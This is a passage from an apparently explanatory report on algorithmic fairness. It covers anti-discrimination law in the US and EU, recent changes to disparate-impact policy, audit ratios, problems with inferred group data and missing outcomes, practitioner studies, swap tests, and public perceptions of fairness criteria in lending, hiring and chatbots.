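It can be unclear even who counts as an identical comparator. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the US Supreme Court considered employers who had fired gay workers. The majority compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. The employer would have kept the woman, so the majority concluded that sex made the difference. Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that the employer would also have fired a woman attracted to women. The justices agreed on what the employers would do, but disagreed on whether the comparison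 should hold fixed the man's attraction to men or his attraction to his own sex.

A claim of indirect discrimination needs far less causal knowledge than counterfactual fairness does. In Essop v Home Office (2017), older and minority ethnic civil servants had passed a promotion test much less often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the gap. They had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. The employer could then try to justify the test.

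### The legal risk of each criterion

Equal opportunity carries the most legal risk when a decision-maker achieves it by setting a separate threshold for each group. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on employment discrimination, has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In the EU, such thresholds would generally be direct discrimination unless they qualified as positive action, an exception the Court of Justice has limited. In Abrahamsson (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule that favored a sufficiently qualified woman for a university post even over a better-qualified man.

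US lenders face a similar ban. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids credit discrimination, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that applies it. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a credit scoring system may use age if it doesn't count old age against an applicant, but it may not use any other protected attribute as a variable. Special credit programs for disadvantaged groups used to give for-profit lenders a partial way around this, but these lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

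A designer can avoid these bans by using A only during development. The bank could pick a model with a small gap in true positive rates from among those that don't use A as an input. Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) gives this approach some support. The Supreme Court held that New Haven engaged in disparate treatment when it threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. But the Court did not object to an employer considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to every race.

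The approach is less secure in lending. The new regulation prohibits a neutral criterion if it works as a proxy and is designed with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. A lender that chose features to raise approvals in one group might be "advantaging" that group.

Counterfactual fairness faces the same obstacle because it may need A as an input, as the fair price in the red car example did. If A were sex, EU insurers could not charge that price. The Court of Justice ruled in Test-Achats (2011) that they could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even where their risks differed. In effect, the ruling imposes the cruder test, under which the price must stay the same when only A is switched in the file.

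An EU insurer has two legal options left. It can use only features that A does not affect, as in Kusner and colleagues' level 1. Or it can charge each customer the average of the prices for a woman and a man with that customer's features, but this doesn't correct for A's effect on those features.

Lipschitz fairness doesn't require A as an input, but its similarity metric can create liability whether or not it uses A. If a college measures similarity by raw test scores, any unjustified disadvantage in the scores carries over into admissions, and rejected applicants may be able to bring a disparate-impact claim. If the college adds points for race, as in Dwork and colleagues' adjusted metric, it treats applicants differently because of race. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down two universities' race-conscious admissions. The safest metric uses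 only features that the college can show are relevant to the decision.

Randomized rules also pose a problem in lending, because US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, and nothing in an applicant's file can fully explain a refusal decided by lottery.

### US policy on disparate impact since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) also describes instructions to review pending cases that rely on disparate-impact theory. "Equality of opportunity" in that title is close to the formal version of the ideal.

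The CFPB removed disparate impact from its lending regulation a year later. It argued that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws whose text mentions the effects of actions, and that ECOA contains no such words. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from individuals, and a majority of all comments opposed it.

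The CFPB also worried that the old rule led lenders to consider protected characteristics to avoid liability. This concern is partly justified, since adjusting a finished model's predictions to remove a gap requires knowing people's groups. But a lender can also reduce a gap by choosing better features or a better target, as the health tool shows.

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend it during the case, and written arguments continue until January 12, 2027. Lenders must therefore follow it for now. Separately, the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and states such as Massachusetts enforce their own laws.

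Employment law has changed less, because Congress accepted disparate impact when it amended Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government on the law, acknowledges this history. But in June 2026 it concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they push employers to discriminate by race. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not change the statute or end claims by private workers or under state law.

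If courts adopted the opinion's reasoning, workers would find it much harder to win. As the Justice Department summarizes it, an employer would need to show only that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The worker would have to find an equally effective alternative. An employer could then reject a fairer hiring model for being slightly less accurate.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion could make it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Employers that stop testing still risk private lawsuits, and those that test and then adjust their results by race risk disparate treatment claims.

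### The ratio that auditors calculate

The best-known numerical test comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a looser version of demographic parity, and a low ratio does not by itself make a practice illegal. The EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reports. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

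New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 uses a similar ratio. It forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers must publish the ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

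Suppose that the figures in the first loan example described hiring, with 80 of 100 applicants in group 0 and 60 of 100 in group 1 able to do the job well:

| Decisions | Hired in group 0 | Hired in group 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ones | 77 | 55 | 0.71 |
| True positive rate of 90% and false positive rate of 25% in both groups | 77 | 64 | 0.83 |
| Perfect prediction | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |

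The employer with equalized odds passes the four-fifths rule only because it hires some people who can't do the job. A perfect predictor fails the rule, though the employer could easily defend it as job-related. The ratio of selection rates is useful for deciding where to investigate, but it doesn't test for equality of opportunity because it doesn't account for who was qualified.

### Missing and inferred group membership

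European companies have often avoided recording ethnicity because the EU's data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes ethnicity, religion and health but not sex. Article 10(5) of the 2024 EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

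This permission would let a provider measure true positive rates by ethnicity and retrain its model. It probably wouldn't let a bank ask all new applicants for their ethnicity to apply a group threshold, and it gives no exemption from the ban on direct discrimination. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the companies that use them. It also proposed postponing the high-risk rules, originally due to apply from August 2026.

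US regulators have moved towards collecting less data. ECOA's regulation already prevents most lenders from asking about race, with exceptions such as tests of their own compliance. A separate rule requires lenders to report data on small-business loans. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed detailed racial and ethnic categories, prices and reasons for refusal from these reports in May 2026, and lenders have until January 1, 2028 to comply. Without the detailed categories, an auditor could miss a subgroup that does badly within a broad group that does well.

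The EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending the yearly reports, begun in 1966, in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. Ending them could affect efforts to protect workers from discrimination (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The reports cannot measure equality of opportunity, because they leave out the qualified applicants an employer rejected.

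When group membership is missing, researchers often infer it from names and addresses. Errors in the inferred membership can hide or exaggerate a gap between groups. In the first loan example, the bank approved 72 of 80 repayers in group 0 and 45 of 60 in group 1, so the true positive rates differed by 15 percentage points. Suppose the method puts a random fifth of each group's repayers in the wrong group. The measured rates become 88% and 79%, and the measured gap falls to 9 points.

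Now suppose the errors depend on where people live. Of the 60 repayers in group 1, 40 live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to that group, and the bank approves 26 of them. The other 20 live elsewhere, and the bank approves 19 of them. A method that infers group membership from neighbourhood puts those 20 in group 0. The measured true positive rates are then 91% for group 0 and 65% for group 1, a gap of 26 points. An auditor who doesn't know how the errors arise can't tell whether the true gap is larger or smaller than the measured one. New York City's guidance on its hiring law does not let auditors use inferred group membership.

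### Outcomes for accepted people only

A bank's own records show repayment only for the people it approved. If the bank calculates the true positive rate of its past decisions from these records, it gets 100% in every group, since every repayer it knows about got a loan.

With no information about refused applicants, the bank can only give a range for each group's true positive rate. In the example it refused 23 people in group 0 and 45 in group 1. If none of them would have repaid, both rates are 100%. If all of them would have, the rates are 76% for group 0 and 50% for group 1. The ranges overlap, so the bank cannot tell which group's repayers it refuses more often.

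The same gap in the data can make a new model look fair. Suppose the bank tests one on its past borrowers:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers who repaid | 72 | 45 |
| Of these, the new model approves | 64 | 40 |
| True positive rate the bank measures | 89% | 89% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 8 | 15 |
| Of these, the new model would approve | 4 | 5 |
| Actual true positive rate | 85% | 75% |

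The new model appears to satisfy equal opportunity because the test leaves out the people the old decisions misjudged, and more of those people are in group 1.

Predictive parity is easier to check because it concerns only approved people. At the original bank, 94% of borrowers in group 0 and 82% in group 1 repaid. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the bank was too generous to group 1, although it rejected a larger share of the people who would have repaid in group 1 than in group 0. A bank that chooses its criterion by what it can measure may therefore misjudge which group it treats worse.

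The most reliable remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. If the bank had refused 4,500 people in group 1, it could lend to 450 of them. If 150 repaid, it could estimate that about 1,500 of the 4,500 would have repaid. The other 300 loans would be bad. If a bad loan loses about 4.6 times what a good one earns, as assumed in the credit score study, the experiment's net loss would equal the profit from about 1,230 good loans.

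Records from other lenders are cheaper. The credit score study counted defaults on any account, so it could include people whom a particular lender had refused. It couldn't show how people without any credit would have repaid, and many of them may have had none because of past discrimination.

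## How do practitioners choose and test?

Practitioners who measure fairness mostly compare groups, and many software teams use no explicit criterion. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 people who work on AI software, with backgrounds across 23 countries. To decide what fairness required of a project, eleven interviewees relied on data work such as cleaning and rebalancing, ten on discussions with stakeholders or experts, and only one used fairness metrics. Ten said their organizations kept no official record of fairness requirements. Some confused fairness with accuracy at first.

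Such a small sample can't show how common these habits are, but older research found similar problems. For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at ten large companies and surveyed another 267. According to Boufaied and colleagues' summary, researchers focused on metrics and on removing bias from algorithms, while practitioners cared more about collecting better data and auditing with little demographic information. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) reports that practitioners often felt unprepared for or overwhelmed by fairness tools and checklists.

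According to Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, AI experts usually measure fairness by choosing one protected attribute, or a few, and applying the same metric to each. They tend to prefer popular metrics that are easy to calculate, especially demographic parity, and sometimes reuse the metrics from an earlier evaluation. They often accept a ratio of at least 80% between groups' approval rates, or a gap of up to 10%.

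Research on software fairness shows a similar pattern. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists five kinds of metric, four of which are about groups. The studies it covers measure individual fairness in many different ways, and only two use counterfactual fairness.

The inputs explain much of this. Comparing groups needs only records, while the individual criteria need a similarity metric or a causal model.

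Companies also take definitions from the law. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes an audit of pymetrics, a hiring vendor that defined fairness as avoiding both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The auditors checked whether the vendor followed its definition. Such an audit is useful to an employer who accepts that definition, but it doesn't show that the definition is appropriate for the hiring decision.

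An employer may also combine tools from several vendors. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a résumé reader that ignores protected attributes, a ranking tool designed for demographic parity and an employer's cut-off that passes the four-fifths rule. Each part can look compliant while the whole process discriminates. Suppose two stages each select group 1 at 85% of group 0's rate. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but group 1's overall selection rate is only 72% of group 0's, which fails it. The employer therefore needs to test the whole process.

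### Toolkits and choice guides

Two well-known free toolkits are AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), from IBM, and Fairlearn, from Microsoft. Both can compare true positive rates across groups, so practitioners can use them to test for equal opportunity. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes them as working mainly at the group level and leaving users to put together an audit themselves.

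Support for the individual criteria is much weaker. AIF360 has a consistency score that compares each person's prediction with those for her nearest neighbours. The neighbours are found from the recorded features, and no one judges which differences matter, so the score is only a rough check of Lipschitz fairness. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither toolkit is designed for data in which each person appears both as she is and in an altered version. A user testing counterfactual fairness would have to build a causal model and generate the altered versions separately.

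Published guides to choosing a criterion start from different questions:

- Google's *Fairness* course material first considers whether group membership is known for enough people. If so, the choice depends on the goal. Demographic parity may suit equal representation, and equality of opportunity may suit equal opportunity.
- *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) lists what each criterion needs. Individual fairness needs a well-defined similarity measure. Counterfactual fairness needs a known protected attribute and a counterfactual that means something, and the guide recommends it for auditing.
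- Carey and Wu start from the moral and legal ideas behind each metric, so that the choice is not purely technical.
- *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022) describes an early decision-making framework for recommender systems, developed through interviews with practitioners. It starts from the context in which they work.

Google's second question helps little, because someone who already knows that the goal is equal opportunity hardly needs a guide. Neither question covers whether the recorded outcomes can be trusted, although equal opportunity depends on trustworthy outcomes.

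Google also uses "counterfactual fairness" for a different criterion from Kusner and colleagues'. Google's version requires the same prediction for two real people from different groups whose files are otherwise identical. This is closer to Lipschitz fairness, applied only to people at a distance of 0. Google recommends it when few people's groups are known, but there may then be very few pairs to compare. In Google's example, only six of 100 college applicants have a recorded group, three in each. That gives at most nine pairs, most of which probably differ in other ways too.

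The business analytics guide deals better with this problem by making the inputs a condition for using each criterion.

### Changing only the name

Many audits of hiring software now use attribute-swap tests, a version of the cruder counterfactual test. The auditor changes only a name or some other sign of a protected attribute. The method comes from experiments with matched résumés. Yashwant and colleagues cite a well-known 2004 study in which résumés with distinctively White-sounding names got more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with distinctively Black-sounding names. They also cite 2024 research showing that changing names can alter the hiring decisions of large language models.

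Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, automated the whole procedure. Language models wrote résumés for 100 invented candidates, without any sign of group membership. They then made nine versions of each, adding signs of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability but keeping the qualifications the same. Some candidates suited the jobs and others did not, so the test could detect both qualified people moving down the ranking and unqualified people moving up.

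A ranking program then compared all the candidates with five job descriptions. The researchers calculated nine measures for each of the nine altered versions and the neutral one, for a total of 90 results. At the usual 5% significance level, four or five of 90 tests would look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Changes in scores, places on the shortlist, and true and false positive rates all stayed within the chosen tolerances. Two other measures, the average change in rank and the quality of the ranking, gave borderline results. One borderline result was for the neutral résumés, which contained no sign of group membership, so a warning from this kind of audit isn't always evidence of bias. The study was a demonstration with invented candidates and a typical ranking method, so its results don't show how any employer's system treats real applicants.

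Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than satisfying counterfactual fairness, because the features that group membership influences stay fixed. Suppose a screening program never reads names and invites everyone with at least seven years of experience. A woman has six years because she took time off to care for her children, and according to a causal model she would have had eight as a man:

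| Version of the applicant | Years of experience | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual résumé | 6 | Rejected |
| The same résumé with a man's name | 6 | Rejected |
| Her résumé if she had been a man | 8 | Invited |

The program passes the swap test but is not counterfactually fair, and the red car example showed that the reverse can also happen. An auditor therefore can't treat the swap test as an easier version of counterfactual fairness.

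In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) show that a model can pass the swap test and still leave most of the gap in positive predictions between groups. They get two predictions from a model for each person, one for each value of the protected attribute, and average them. The other features don't change, so the average passes the swap test automatically. With three kinds of model on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data, at least 62% of the gap always remained. Under the conditions of Rosenblatt and Witter's first theorem, predictions with a remaining gap are not counterfactually fair. Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that their definition of counterfactual fairness leaves out the causal part of the original.

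Changing only the attribute can also produce unrealistic people. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, point out that because of segregation, changing someone's race but not her ZIP code may produce a combination that hardly exists. They instead match each borrower with a real one from the other group who had the same outcome and similar finances. This comparison is more realistic, but it keeps income and savings almost the same, so it doesn't show what a borrower's finances would have been in the other group, and they don't claim that it does.

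Swap tests are still worth running. They need no causal model or records of which groups real people belong to, and a clear failure shows that the name itself affects the system's output. They are especially useful for language models, which take whole résumés as input and can be influenced by a name even if nobody designed them to be.

### What do lay people consider fair?

Some researchers have tried to learn which criterion the public prefers. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) asked 200 US residents to judge three ways of dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants. The lender could give everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates of 90% and 10%, for example, the last option gives them $45,000 and $5,000.

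People rated the proportional division as fairer than the equal split at every pair of rates they saw. They preferred the equal split to giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate when the rates were 55% and 50%, but not when they were 90% and 10%. In a second experiment, 1,800 other people were also told whether each applicant was Black or white, and they again generally favoured the proportional division. When the rates were 70% and 40%, they preferred the equal split to giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate only if that applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues see this as some support for affirmative action.

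These results are compatible with Lipschitz fairness, which allows the proportional division if the metric puts the applicants far enough apart. But the results suggest that people also want treatment to differ when applicants differ, which the Lipschitz condition never requires.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) studied group criteria in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* and reached a different result. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each person answered up to 20 questions. Each question showed two algorithms' predictions for the same ten people, along with the true outcomes, race and gender, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. The researchers then worked out which criterion best fitted each person's answers, and for most people in both scenarios it was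 demographic parity.

Later studies in Britain let people choose from a wider range of criteria. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without AI training ranked metrics for a credit-rating model. Luo and colleagues had 26 people choose which features to protect in a similar model and pick a metric for each, producing 128 choices. Both studies included conditional statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as in their savings.

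| Criterion | Srivastava and colleagues, crime | Srivastava and colleagues, cancer | *EARN Fairness*, first choices of 18 people | Luo and colleagues, 128 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | Not compared | 0% | 1 | 20 |
| Counterfactual fairness, swap version | Not compared | Not compared | 6 | 31 |
| Consistency with similar people | Not compared | Not compared | 5 | 18 |
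| Conditional statistical parity | Not compared | Not compared | 7 | 18 |

In Luo and colleagues' *EARN Fairness* study, two participants ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first. Participants also designed their own metrics 28 times, often by combining existing ones.

The studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Srivastava and colleagues offered no individual criteria and inferred people's preferences from their reactions to small sets of predictions. When they showed 20 people per scenario the gaps on each measure, demographic parity still fitted 17 in the crime scenario, but only nine in the cancer scenario. They also did not compare demographic parity with equal opportunity for defendants, which would require equal false positive rates among people who don't reoffend.

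The British participants read explanations of each metric and spent much longer on the task. Luo and colleagues' sessions took almost two hours, yet nine people still said the metrics took a lot of time and effort to understand. The researchers also left out four of their 30 recruits, who thought fairness meant judging applicants by their ability to repay. The 31 votes for counterfactual fairness were for the swap version, so they do not show that people want lenders to correct for the effects of group membership on savings or income.

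People's judgments also depend on why groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people, most with some knowledge of machine learning, about systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. When separate models for the two groups were equally accurate, or their accuracy was unknown, people preferred a final system that was equally accurate for both groups. When one model was ten percentage points more accurate than the other, they gave the highest average rating to a final system that kept this gap.

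One alternative was to raise accuracy for the worse-served group to the other group's level. With accuracies of 88% and 78%, for example, raising the 78% to 88% would help one group without harming the other. People still tended to rate this as less fair than keeping the gap, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original accuracies as a reference point. That may explain the ratings, but it hardly justifies giving patients a less accurate system.

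*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that research of this kind assumes people are good judges of what is fair. The objection seems right if the aim is to choose a criterion by vote. Public judgments are more useful for learning whether people will accept a system, or which differences between applicants they consider relevant.

### Four questions for choosing a test

An organization can narrow its choice by asking which of the necessary inputs it has:

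| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Are the labels trusted? | Compare true positive rates across groups | Look for a better target before testing equal opportunity |
| Is there an agreed similarity metric? | Test Lipschitz fairness on scores and decisions | Ask people about particular pairs and test only those |
| Is there a defensible causal model? | Estimate each person's counterfactual prediction and allow for uncertainty | Run a swap test, and draw conclusions only about direct effects |
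| Is group membership known? | Measure gaps between groups | Ask a sample of people to state their group, or infer membership and report a range |

The labels come first because a bad target can also make the other tests unreliable. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, learned their metric from income labels, and a causal model of repayment depends on how the lender recorded repayment. An organization can use the four answers to work out which criteria it can test. If two of those conflict, it still has to decide which matters more.

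Here are typical answers for three uses:

| | Lending | Screening job applicants | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels | Mostly, but only for approved applicants | Rarely | Only for tasks with answers that people can check |
| Agreed metric | For nearly identical files | For some job requirements | For some requests |
| Defensible causal model | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Known group membership | Usually inferred | Often, for applicants who state it | Rarely |
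| Where to start | True positive rates | Selection rates and swap tests | Swap tests on the quality of answers |

A lender has the best case for equal opportunity, since repayment is close to what the decision should depend on. It first needs some evidence about refused applicants, and if it has to infer applicants' groups, it should report a range for the gap in true positive rates. US lenders can't close the gap by setting separate thresholds by race, but they can look for a better model.

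The lender can also test Lipschitz fairness on pairs of applicants everyone would consider alike. This works better for interest rates than for yes-or-no approvals, because rates can change gradually from one applicant to the next. Without a defensible causal model, the lender shouldn't describe its decisions as counterfactually fair, even if they pass a swap test.

An employer usually has worse labels. Past hiring decisions record whom managers liked, and performance reviews exist only for the people they hired. A program that copied biased hiring decisions would pass a test that used those decisions as labels, like the program that predicted arrests. The employer could give a random sample of applicants a work test, have assessors mark it without seeing names, and use the marks as labels. Until then, it can compare groups' selection rates at every stage of hiring to find stages that need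 investigation, and use swap tests to check whether names affect the results.

It can also ask people who know the job which pairs of applicants deserve the same treatment, as Jung and colleagues did for pairs of defendants. If a career break doesn't matter for the job, the assessors can say that two applicants who differ only in this way should have the same chance. This protects the woman with six years of experience only if they also agree that her two missing years don't matter, which a swap test on her name doesn't examine.

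A general-purpose chatbot doesn't usually select people, so most of its uses have no outcome Y or true positive rate. For tasks with checkable answers, such as explaining a tax rule, a tester can compare how often users from different groups get a correct answer. Testing counterfactual fairness would require a causal model that predicts what a user would have asked, and in what words, if she had belonged to another group. Nobody has a credible way to do this for every possible conversation.

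A tester can send a chatbot the same request under different names or in different dialects, then have people rate the answers without seeing which name or dialect produced each one. Each version needs many repetitions, because a chatbot's answers vary even to the same request. The raters also need to know when a difference is appropriate. A user's age can matter for a question about medicine but not for help with a cover letter, so whether two users count as similar depends on the request.

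The wording of the requests matters too. One practitioner told Boufaied and colleagues that his team rephrased its questions to a chatbot many times and picked the versions that made its behaviour least sensitive to protected attributes. This could help a company that writes all the prompts itself, but it would be a misleading test of a public chatbot, because users choose their own words. If an employer uses the chatbot to rank résumés, the answers in the job-screening column apply instead.
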